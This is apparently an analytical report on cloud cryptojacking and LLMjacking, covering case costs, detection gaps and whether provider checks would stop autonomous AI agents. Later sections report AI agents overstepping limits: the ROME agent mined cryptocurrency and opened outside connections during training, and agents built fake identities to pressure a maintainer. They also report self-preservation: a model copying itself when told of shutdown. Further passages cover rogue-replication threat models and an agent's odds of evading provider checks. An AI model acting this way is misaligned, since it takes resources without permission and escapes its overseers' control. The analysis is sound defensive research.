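Europol puts the earnings of a hacker arrested in Ukraine at more than $2 million. The Ukrainian police say he made nearly $2 million over two years, according to OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024). The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware* reports that he began in 2021 by guessing the passwords of 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest online retailers, which the police did not name. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in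 Ukraine* quotes a police statement that he created more than a million virtual computers.

If these figures are right, he earned about $1,300 per account but only about two dollars per virtual computer. So the typical machine probably ran for hours or days, and he kept replacing the ones he lost. A two-year campaign can consist of very short thefts, so its length doesn't show how long the provider took to find each miner. It is unclear from these reports whether the mining stopped when the provider went to Europol or continued until the arrest.

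Ukrainian police arrested another man in 2025. He allegedly broke into more than 5,000 accounts at an international hosting company and started virtual machines to mine cryptocurrency (Antoniuk, *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency*). The police estimate the company's loss at $4.5 million, or about $900 per account, but didn't say how much he earned.

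### Twelve cases side by side

The table covers these cases and the main ones from earlier sections. The cost column also gives the type of each figure.

| Case | Start-up time | Detection lag | Stopping lag | Cost | Coins earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2021 sample | 22 seconds or less to download, in 58% of timed cases | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Alphabet's test machine | Not reported | Not reported | Under 60 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
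| AWS campaign, November 2025 | 10 minutes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Azure attacks seen by Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Over $300,000 (fees) | Not reported |
| AMBERSQUID, 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Over $10,000 a day (estimate) | Not reported |
| USAID, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About $500,000 (charges) | Not reported |
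| Ukraine, arrest in 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About $2 million |
| Ukraine, arrest in 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | $4.5 million (police estimate) | Not reported |
| TeamTNT, up to 2022 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | $429,000 (estimate from AWS prices) | $8,120 |
| PURPLEURCHIN, 2022 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | $103,000 (list price, hypothetical) | $137 (hypothetical) |
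| Parks, 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Over $3.5 million (value of the computing, largely unpaid) | Nearly $1 million |
| Ho, 2017–2018 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | $5.4 million (value of the computing, partly paid and refunded) | Not reported |

The detection lag is missing for all twelve cases, and the stopping lag is missing for all but Alphabet's test machine. Intruders cause some of these gaps. Jon Clay of the security vendor Trend Micro told FedScoop that they often install their miners, erase the traces of what they did before and switch off security software. Victims cause other gaps when they restart or shut down a machine, which erases everything in its memory. Google Cloud estimates that copying a disk first takes 10 to 30 minutes if the investigators already have access, and hours to days if they don't.

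Lost evidence can't explain all the gaps, though. When an intruder orders new machines, the provider meters each one from start to finish for billing. It also knows when it sent its first alert. AWS and Microsoft could therefore probably calculate both delays for many of the attacks they describe, even if the intruder erased every trace inside the machines.

### What an hour costs

If *n* machines each cost *p* dollars an hour and run for *h* hours, the loss is

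*L* = *n* × *p* × *h*.

When all the machines start and stop together, *h* is the detection lag plus the stopping lag. Otherwise, the sum of the hours each machine ran replaces *n* × *h*. *h* excludes start-up time because nothing is mining yet.

In the AWS campaign, the intruder initially requested 280 machines. The table below applies the formula to that number at two round hourly prices, $1 for an ordinary machine and $10 for one with graphics processors. AWS's actual prices depend on the machine and the region.

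| Running time | At $1 an hour | At $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $47 | $467 |
| One day | $6,720 | $67,200 |
| 30 days | $201,600 | $2,016,000 |

A provider that can't prevent the mining can still make it almost harmless by ending it within ten minutes. At the lower price, the victim would lose $47, and a thief who earned two cents for every dollar of computing would make less than a dollar. Over a month, the same machines would cost the victim more than $200,000 and earn the thief about $4,000.

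The formula can also be used to check published losses. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether its figure of more than $300,000 is one victim's bill or the total for several. It would take 280 machines about 45 days to run up that much at a dollar an hour each, or four and a half days at ten dollars. ADMIN's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* repeats a claim from Google's September 2022 report that a single attack can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. This is plausible for expensive machines, but at a dollar an hour each, an intruder would need about 2,800 machines to reach $200,000 in three days, far more than the older default AWS quota allowed in one region.

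Rescana's *AWS Cryptomining Attack* reports that the intruder in the November 2025 campaign deployed up to 999 virtual machines in a single attack, but 999 was only the maximum setting for each group. A loss estimate that treats it as the number of machines actually running could be several times too high.

### What a dollar of stolen computing earns

The most quoted comparison of victims' losses with attackers' earnings concerns TeamTNT, a group, or possibly one person, that had been breaking into poorly protected cloud servers since 2019. Sysdig (2022) traced about 39 Monero coins, worth $8,120 at April 2022 prices, to wallets it found in TeamTNT's software. It estimated the victims' costs at $429,000, or $53 for every dollar TeamTNT earned.

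Sysdig estimated the cost to TeamTNT's victims from its own tests, not from their bills. Its researchers mined on various AWS machines and found that one coin cost a median of about $11,000. They multiplied this by the 39 coins TeamTNT had mined, which gives about $429,000. One coin was worth about $208, so the estimated cost was about $53 for every $1 of Monero mined. This ratio doesn't depend on how many coins TeamTNT mined, but it would have halved if the price of Monero had doubled.

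The victims may have paid much less than $429,000. TeamTNT mostly broke into servers that were already running, and a customer who rents a machine by the hour often pays the same whether it is busy or idle. The extra cost depends on how the provider charges. In Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, researchers ran a miner on one of their own machines, which raised its average processor use from 13% to 100%. They estimated that this would raise the monthly cost, which they describe as electricity, from $20 to $130. Neither estimate includes other harms, such as slower service for the victim's own customers.

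If anything, Sysdig's total for the coins is too low. The company expects the group had other wallets, and the group had begun routing its mining through a relay that kept the wallet's address off the hijacked machines.

Earnings per dollar of computing differed by a factor of about 200 across these three cases. TeamTNT earned about 2 cents per dollar. Parks earned about 28 cents, based on the US Department of Justice's figures of nearly $1 million in coins and more than $3.5 million in computing. PURPLEURCHIN earned an estimated 0.13 cents using free GitHub accounts.

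Much of the gap between Parks and TeamTNT probably comes from the hardware and the year. Parks ordered graphics processors and mined Ether, among other coins, in 2021, when prices were high. TeamTNT mined Monero on ordinary processors. The GitHub estimate also assumes Monero and ordinary processors, but its return is 14 times lower than TeamTNT's. If the $137 was the price of one coin, mining one coin cost $103,000 on GitHub and $11,000 on AWS, so the fall in the coin's price from $208 to $137 explains only a small part of that difference. GitHub's machines may have been slower or more expensive for the work they did, and the two figures may have been calculated differently.

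Clark's figure of $53 for PURPLEURCHIN is the same as Sysdig's ratio for TeamTNT, so he probably attributed it to the wrong group.

These ratios support Microsoft's claim that nobody can profit by mining on cloud machines at the normal price. Even at Parks's rate, a paying customer would have lost 72 cents of every dollar spent. But the ratios vary too much to work out a victim's loss from a thief's earnings. The $2 million from the first Ukrainian case would correspond to about $7 million of computing at Parks's rate and more than $100 million at TeamTNT's.

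### Who pays, and who wants it to stop

Europol says that hijacked customers are left with "huge cloud bills", as the shared responsibility rule would suggest, but the provider sometimes pays. The providers refunded the payments that Marc Merrill's staff had made for Ho's mining, and the Ukrainian police describe the $4.5 million in the 2025 case as the hosting company's loss. FedScoop doesn't say whether Microsoft cancelled any of USAID's charges.

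Google's protection programme gives some customers more predictable help with the bill for mining that Google failed to detect, so Google has a financial reason to raise the alert quickly. The programme does less to shorten the time between the alert and the miner being stopped, because a customer who ignored an alert presumably can't claim that Google missed the miner.

A provider's incentive to stop mining in a stolen account depends on how much of the bill it forgives. Let *k* be the provider's cost for each dollar it bills, and *r* the share of the stolen bill that it refunds or never collects. For each dollar of stolen computing, the provider ends up with

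(1 − *r*) − *k*.

The provider makes money on the theft whenever *r* is less than 1 − *k*. As an invented example, suppose its costs are 70% of its prices (*k* = 0.7). At a dollar an hour each, the 280 machines run up a bill of $6,720 in a day and cost the provider $4,704. If the victim pays in full, the provider makes $2,016. If the provider refunds half the bill, it loses $1,344. It breaks even if it refunds 30%.

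If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the provider's cost might be only 10% of the price, so it would lose money only if it forgave more than 90% of the bill. When graphics processors are scarce, a thief's order may displace a paying customer's, so the provider gives up nearly the full price and almost any refund leaves it worse off. By this reasoning, a provider should look hardest for miners on free trials and scarce machines, and least on ordinary machines billed to a customer who can pay.

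Providers don't act on that calculation alone. Microsoft told USAID about its intruder, AWS restricts leaked keys, and a provider started the investigation that led to the arrest in Mykolaiv. A customer who gets a surprise half-million-dollar bill may also move to a competitor, which would cost the provider far more than it made from the theft. Still, the customer loses most from a slow response, while the provider has the best view of the orders and the power to stop them.

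Full refunds for everyone would change the provider's incentive, but customers who never paid for stolen computing would have less reason to require a second proof of identity or cut their unused quotas. Google addresses this problem in its programme by helping only customers who have followed its advice on detection.

### The attempts nobody counts

It would be natural to use these cases to work out how often a provider's checks succeed. They can't answer that. Suppose that a provider blocks *b* attempts before any miner starts, finds *c* miners after they have started, and never finds another *u*. The share of attempts that get past the first checks is

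(*c* + *u*) / (*b* + *c* + *u*).

Published cases include only some of *c*, and they don't show what share of attempts got through. Suppose ten miners at one provider were reported. If the provider blocked another 990 attempts and missed no others, 1% of attempts got through. If it blocked 10 and missed 80 others, 90% got through.

Blocked attempts rarely become news. FedScoop, citing only an unnamed person familiar with the incident, reported that in 2019 hackers found a federal agency's AWS keys on GitHub and used them to get at its cloud resources, but that the breach was unsuccessful. FedScoop left out the important detail of what stopped the hackers.

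Some miners are never found, so they are missing from the record. A miner that uses spare capacity on a fixed-price server adds nothing to the bill, so the owner has little reason to look for it. In a large company's account, a miner's charges can go unnoticed among the ordinary ones.

Google's 86% is the share of 50 known break-ins that led to mining, so it does not measure how often miners succeed. Heavy processor use may also have made the mining break-ins easier to find than quieter ones. ADMIN gives the corresponding figure from September 2022 as 65%, but that figure refers to compromised accounts while the earlier one refers to machines, so the fall may not be real.

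How investigators choose cases can greatly affect how common mining appears. The 2026 Google report also includes a sample of cases across several cloud companies from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Intruders went after data in 73% of those cases and hijacked cloud resources in only 5%, and the examples of hijacking involve phishing and text-message scams, not mining. Mining may have become less common since 2021, but miners would be rare in this sample even if they were widespread, because a company that hires Mandiant has usually lost something worth more than computing time. Google notes separately that its figures on how intruders got in come from a subset of what it observed and may not represent all customers.

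Even a complete list of the miners running on one day would overstate how long miners typically run. If equal numbers of one-day and thirty-day miners start every day, thirty times as many of the thirty-day miners will be running on any given day. A list of every miner that started during a month would include equal numbers of both.

A provider could fill much of this gap with its own records and tests. It already knows how many orders it refuses, and it could investigate a random sample of them to see how many came from miners. To estimate how many miners it misses, it could run its own in ordinary-looking accounts and record how many its checks find and how long that takes. Unit 42 ran a similar test when it deliberately published AWS keys and timed the response. That is why there are figures to the second for leaked keys but none for the detection of a running miner.

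## Stolen accounts that run AI models instead of miners

A thief with a stolen cloud account can also use it to run AI models, possibly the same ones the victim's staff use. This is called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), which write text and code. Some thieves call a model that the provider already runs, while others rent machines with graphics processors and install a model themselves. An AI agent can also misuse machines that its owner gave it, without anyone stealing an account. Providers can detect miners by their contact with a mining pool, but running an AI model doesn't require a pool, so providers have to look for other signs.

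### Calling a model with a stolen key

A customer's program uses a hosted model by sending a request with a key. The provider runs the model on its own machines, returns the answer and charges by the token, a small piece of text. A thief with the key sends requests in the same way. The thief doesn't order any machines, so the quota on virtual machines doesn't apply, and there is no unwanted program in memory for a scanner to find.

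Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes intruders who stole AWS keys through a flawed web server and tested what the keys could do on several AI services, probably to sell access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig later estimated that using the most advanced models could cost over $100,000 a day.

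### Bills of up to a million dollars

By 2026, some victims were facing bills that large. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant investigators, found that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access (quoted in The Hacker News, *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million*, 2026). A miner using machines with graphics processors at $10 an hour each would need to run more than 400 of them all day to cost a victim $100,000.

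Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one of the largest cases. Someone who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's costs came to nearly $1 million. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost about $2 and the thief spent roughly $125,000 an hour. At that rate, Google could have reported a daily figure far higher than "exceeding $100,000", so the bill may have built up over a longer period. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says costs can reach six digits in six minutes, which would be at least $24 million a day, far more than in any of the reported cases.

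Jet Night offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit at that price by using stolen keys. According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million*, services like this forward each subscriber's request to the model with a stolen key and pass back the answer.

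Reselling access doesn't clearly earn more than mining per dollar of stolen computing. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Financial Times article, reports discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, the seller collects three cents per dollar of the normal price, close to the two cents TeamTNT earned from mining. Jet Night charges more, but a subscriber with an unlimited plan can use far more than $60 worth of tokens, and the published accounts don't include its number of subscribers. The thief's main advantage is that they can spend $100,000 in a day without starting a machine. But unlike a miner, who can always mine more coins, a reseller needs enough customers to use the tokens.

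### What gave the thieves away

High spending is an obvious sign of LLMjacking, but it can appear late. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* describes the invoice as a late warning and notes that the provider treats stolen calls as ordinary use. Providers can take a day or more to convert usage into charges, and in the worst cases a day of stolen use would cost over $100,000.

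Jet Night announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. The published accounts don't report what alerted those victims or, as with the miners, how long detection took.

Clubic reports that some thieves try to avoid attention while testing a stolen key by sending requests that limit the answer to a single token. Such a request shows that the key works but costs too little to trigger a spending alert. A customer could look for these requests directly, but legitimate programs also send them to check that a service is available.

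The clearest early sign is someone turning on an AI service that the company doesn't use. Help Net Security reports that thieves did this in several of the incidents Mandiant investigated. A company that normally has no AI traffic can treat any call to a model as suspicious, just as graphics processors stood out in the three-hour Azure attack.

Theft is harder to notice at a company that already uses AI heavily. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use, which makes this a good time for intruders to go unnoticed. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a day on AI models and a thief adds $1,000. The 5% increase could easily pass for normal variation, but it costs the company $30,000 a month. Thefts this small are also unlikely to appear among Mandiant's cases.

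When a thief resells access to a stolen account, the mix of requests is unusual because they come from many different people. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case in which the security firm CrowdStrike saw requests of varied lengths to several models in several regions. This pattern can't prove theft, because a company that has built its own chatbot on a hosted model also forwards requests from thousands of people.

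Limits worked better in that case. The account's permissions blocked the thief from using the models until the thief obtained broader permissions. The thief then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before further use was restricted by the service's rate limit, a cap on requests over a given period. At that speed, the thief would have passed the 500,000 calls of the Jet Night case in about five minutes. Like a quota on machines, a rate limit reduces the loss even if nobody has noticed the thief.

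TechRadar quotes Google's description of a thief who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, which are identities for programs, to get around rate limits. A limit on the whole company's use would still apply in this case, whereas a limit on each service account resets with every new account.

### A miner on an AI gateway

In June 2026, the security vendor Darktrace saw mining and attempted LLMjacking at one customer within two days. The mining was much easier to recognise. Darktrace's report, which KBI.Media republished as *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, concerns an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's staff and programs to AI models. The gateway ran on AWS and had permission to use the models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service.

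The gateway accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet. Darktrace saw many that looked like password guessing but couldn't confirm that any succeeded. On 12 June, the gateway downloaded a file from an address that appeared to host mining software, and a few minutes later it began contacting a mining pool. The connection used the same encryption and port as ordinary web traffic, but Darktrace's software recognised the destination and raised a high-priority alert. Its analysts passed the alert on to the customer, and someone later shut the gateway down. Darktrace doesn't say how long the miner ran.

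The next day, someone used another user's key from the same environment to try to list and call Bedrock models, but the attempts failed. Darktrace's software flagged an unfamiliar way of connecting and an attempt to create a new user, but it had no indicator of LLMjacking as specific as a pool address is for mining. Darktrace found too little evidence to link this activity to the miner.

Other attackers have put miners on AI systems. Microsoft (2026) describes a miner on Kestra, a program for automating workflows. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz recorded mining on decoy AI servers it ran for 90 days.

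Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. But the intruder on the gateway mined cryptocurrency, even though the machine had access to AI models that could have been resold for far more. A script that installs the same miner on every server it breaks into would explain this. Such scripts still work, so LLMjacking may add to mining rather than replace it.

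### Running a model on rented machines

A thief can avoid the provider's hosted models by renting machines and installing a model on them. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a case from an earlier Google report, published in September 2026. The intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token a developer had accidentally exposed, then turned on Google's AI service, set up an AI gateway and agent software that anyone on the internet could reach, and requested a higher quota for graphics processors. Several large machines ran at the company's expense. ITmedia doesn't give the cost or say how Google handled the quota request.

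Such a request can be an early warning here, as it was on Azure. Once the machines are running, the provider has much less evidence than it would with a miner. The machines don't connect to a mining pool, a memory scan would find the same software that legitimate AI customers use, and heavy processor use is normal for AI work. The provider therefore has to rely mostly on how the account behaves.

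Running a model this way also keeps the AI company from seeing what the thief does with it. LB.ua reports that AI companies watch for signs of abuse and block accounts, so some sellers promise buyers a free replacement. Avoiding that monitoring is also useful to spies. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of running AI models inside cloud accounts it broke into.

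### Eight minutes to administrator

*The Sub-10-Minute Cloud Takeover*, by the security vendor Qualys, compares the AWS mining campaign of November 2025 with an AI-assisted intrusion later that month. Qualys says that within eight minutes the intruder had moved through 19 identities, used Bedrock models and turned off logging of model use. The original report on the intrusion, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), doesn't support all of these claims.

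Brucato and Clark of Sysdig write that the intruder found a working key in public storage on 28 November. The key allowed changes to the code of a small program with administrator permissions, which the intruder rewrote three times until it produced a new administrator key. The eight minutes cover only this part of the attack. Brucato and Clark don't say how long the rest took, and they write that logging was already off when the intruder checked. The 19 identities amount to only six roles and five users, because the total counts 14 separate sessions with those roles.

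The report's evidence of AI use is indirect. The rewritten program was thorough and appeared very quickly, but a skilled intruder could have prepared most of it in advance. The intruder also tried to enter accounts with placeholder numbers such as 123456789012, and a setup script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. These mistakes are more convincing evidence because language models often invent such details. They suggest that AI wrote some of the code and perhaps chose some of the steps, but they don't show whether an agent ran the attack or a person copied a chatbot's suggestions.

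Another case offers more direct evidence of automation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Mandiant found that a set of AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator.

The intruder in the Sysdig case called nine AI models and then tried five times to start a large machine with graphics processors, but AWS had none available. The intruder then started a smaller machine at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, at a cost of about $2.70. Brucato and Clark don't know why. Someone later revoked the intruder's access before the intruder could set up a program to issue new keys for Bedrock. Brucato and Clark don't say who revoked it, when, or what alerted that person.

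A shortage of machines, not a security check, therefore kept the intruder from the most powerful hardware. Brucato and Clark point out that AWS customers can set rules that block particular types of machine or allow only approved AI models, whatever permissions a user has. Such rules would work even when an intruder moves too fast for anyone to respond, as long as the intruder can't change them.

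### The ROME agent

The ROME agent began mining on machines it was supposed to be using. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a joint team linked to Alibaba, introduces ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate its actions from other systems.

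Alibaba Cloud's firewall service reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. When the violations kept returning across several training runs, the team compared the alert times with its own records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

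The team reports that graphics processors meant for training were used to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, the agent opened a connection that could have let someone at an outside address control the machine. Neither action was part of an assigned task.

Checks on sign-ups, credentials and quotas couldn't have prevented the mining, because the agent already had the machines. High processor use wouldn't have revealed it either, since that is normal on training machines. The mining was discovered through its network traffic. If the agent had used the same processors to run another AI model without making any outside connections, the firewall would not have detected it.

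The cause is much less certain than the alert. The team's account of the incident omits the logs, the amount of computing diverted and the number of coins mined, and it cites no outside investigation. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning. An instrumental step normally helps an agent reach its goal, but mining coins doesn't help a program pass its tests, and the team says the tasks didn't require it.

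The agent may also have run someone else's software with a miner hidden inside. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and a malicious package can start a miner when a user installs it. The logs would still show the agent taking the step that led to the mining. The team chose popular, well-maintained repositories, which makes this less likely. It also knew of the danger, since it later planted malicious files in practice tasks to train the agent to avoid them. But it doesn't say whether it ruled this out for the original incident.

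The team doesn't say who wrote the mining setup or where the coins went. If the agent wrote the setup, that would support the team's view that the behaviour came from the agent. If the coins went to a wallet already known from other malware, the agent had probably run a stranger's miner by accident.

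## Whether the mining record applies to autonomous software

The ROME agent mined on processors its owners had given it. An AI agent could also try to obtain machines that nobody had granted it, as the miners did. Their record is the closest evidence on whether a cloud provider's checks would stop it. The argument from that record has four premises:

1. Autonomous software that tried to obtain computing power would meet the same checks as the miners.
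2. Those checks often let unwanted workloads start, and sometimes let them run for months.
3. Such software could do what the miners' operators did.
4. Its workload would be no easier to recognise than mining, and providers would hunt for it no more eagerly.

If all four are true, automated checks alone would not reliably keep such software out. Even then, an agent might never try to get in, and people might still find and stop one that got through.

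### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, analysed a danger it called "rogue replication". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which an agent, or a small group of agents, becomes able to copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The copies keep running without anyone's permission after the original task has ended, and the organisation that deployed the first agent may believe it has switched everything off.

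The paper places this scenario "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". An organisation can set rules for the agents it deploys, but those rules have little effect on copies running on other people's machines, and no single authority could shut them all down. Each copy still needs a machine, so a company that rents out machines may be able to refuse to host one that its original owner can no longer stop.

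METR has since judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models for both rogue replication and automating AI research. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the publication. The judgement covers only that model and predates the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

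Rogue replication doesn't require a model that values its own survival. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that the motive could be simpler, because training rewards models for solving hard problems by any means they can find, and extra computing power can be one of those means.

### The machines an agent would need

Any spare processor can mine, but a capable AI model needs a machine with enough fast memory to hold its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 graphics processor. A model with 122 billion weights takes up 244 gigabytes and needs at least four A100s.

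Much of the mining record doesn't apply to an agent that has to run its own model on the compute it acquires. GitHub's free build machines and Google's trial accounts are far too small for a large model, so PURPLEURCHIN's 130,000 accounts would have been nearly useless for running one. Providers also have more reason to guard the scarce processors that large models need.

Fewer cases involved graphics processors, but they are more relevant. Quotas and human review didn't stop Parks or the intruders on Azure. In the AI-assisted intrusion of November 2025, however, a shortage kept the intruder from getting the largest machine.

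An agent could avoid the problem by leaving the model where it is and running only a small control program on an ordinary machine. The program would send requests to a hosted model with a stolen key, as in LLMjacking, and two cores would be plenty. But the company hosting the model could stop the agent by revoking the key, and it might notice what the requests were about. Agents built on closed models such as Claude and GPT would normally depend on a host in this way, because the developers keep the weights on their own servers.

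An agent would thus face the same kinds of checks as a miner, but it would be in a weaker position because it would need either machines that are harder to get or continued service from a company that can cut it off. Its chances are probably lower than the miners' successes suggest.

### Trying again

The mining record doesn't show how often attempts succeed, but even a low success rate would be little comfort if an agent could keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does is

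1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 500 attempts, the chance is more than 99%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. For example, if a key lacks permission to create machines, all 500 attempts to create one with that key will fail.

Failure costs a miner almost nothing, but an agent may have more to lose, because a failed attempt could lead its developer to shut it down. If each failure has a chance *s* of ending the agent's attempts for good, the chance that it ever gets through is

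*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

With *p* still at 1%, the agent is certain to get through eventually if *s* is zero. Its chance falls to about 17% if *s* is 5%, and to 2% if *s* is 50%. Tracing even a small share of failed attempts back to their source could therefore greatly reduce the agent's chance of getting through. If nobody traced any, a check twice as good would only delay the agent. No one has measured *s* for agents, and it would be close to zero for an agent that had already escaped its developer's control.

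The longest frauds are weaker evidence about automated checks than their length suggests. Parks and Ho kept theirs going for months because the providers' staff were lenient. The mining jobs that ran for up to 33 months on build services are better evidence that software can miss a workload for a long time, but machines like GitHub's free ones couldn't have run a large model.

### Doing the operators' work

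The people who ran the mining campaigns chose the targets, wrote the software, changed it when a provider added a check, and sold the coins. But ordinary programs already did much of the routine work for groups such as PURPLEURCHIN. An autonomous agent would have to take over the parts that still needed a person.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for some of these skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI model would need to master to copy itself across the internet. They include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations, which cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025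 two models had achieved success rates above 60%.

The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stages that a provider's sign-up and payment checks are meant to guard. They did worse at copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them. A real agent would have to get through every stage in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, although retrying some of them could improve its odds.

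AISI calls the tasks simplified versions of the real actions, and it considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Buying a machine in a test doesn't show that a model could buy one from a provider that is looking for fraud. However, the results cover only models released up to October 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports more recent tests by Palisade Research, in which each agent had to break into another machine through a flawed web application, extract login details and start a working copy of a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with around 5% for Opus 4 in May 2025. Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT can't access theirs, so the researchers had them install Qwen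 instead, which means Claude's 81% is not a rate of copying itself.

Palisade told the agents to replicate, so the test measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. The target machines were also deliberately vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Because the agents broke into machines that were already running, the test didn't measure whether they could get past sign-up checks or quotas.

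Other experiments also concentrate on spreading between machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program built around a language model that operated for seven days in a test network. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a simulation that tests whether an agent copies itself when an automatic process periodically shuts down services to free up resources. This is closer to a provider's clean-up, but the process doesn't look for intruders.

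The evidence on whether agents would try any of this without instructions is mixed. AISI had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously, but Palisade's paper notes that advanced agents have tried to copy themselves out of controlled tests. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* gives the example of an older version of ChatGPT that, in a simulation, tried to copy itself to another drive after receiving a message that it was being shut down. These findings are compatible if "spontaneous" excludes tests that give the model a reason to escape.

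Agents have since created fake online identities outside a simulation, which is relevant because sign-up checks are supposed to catch fake identities. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models created such identities during an AISI test and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. However, they had to persuade a volunteer, not a provider that asks for a payment card.

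The same skill might help an agent deal with human review. The agent could write messages like the ones Parks used to stall his providers, though a demand to pay the last bill would be much harder to handle.

An agent may not need to do everything itself, since a criminal could supply the first account and some money, and restart the agent after a failure. Palisade's paper distinguishes self-copying programs that people release on purpose from agents that act on their own initiative, and finds that the latter face additional barriers. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents than about agents escaping. A provider would receive the same orders in either case, so its checks have to work against both.

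### Recognising an agent and responding to it

An agent running its own model on stolen machines would be as hard to recognise as a thief running a model on them, and so harder to recognise than a miner. Its connections to websites and other services could also look like normal business activity.

Agents have a weakness that miners lack. A miner can do without any one machine, but an agent working on a long task needs to keep its notes and progress. It could store copies of these elsewhere, since they are small, and download an open model again from a public website. At one gigabit per second, a 54-gigabyte model takes about seven minutes to download. But the stored notes need an account that lasts, and every new copy of the agent has to connect to it, which gives investigators something to look for.

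Discovery might also bring a much stronger response to autonomous software than to a miner. A provider that finds a miner in a customer's account typically sends a warning. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July 2026, five days after linking its agents to the attack. No provider in the mining cases had a comparable way to stop every miner at once.

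That response was possible because OpenAI controlled the model. If an agent ran on downloaded weights in a stolen account, the provider might mistake it for an ordinary thief and just email the customer, without realising that a stronger response was needed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists detection and early warning among the challenges in preparing for AI systems that escape human oversight.

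### How long people took to notice in July 2026

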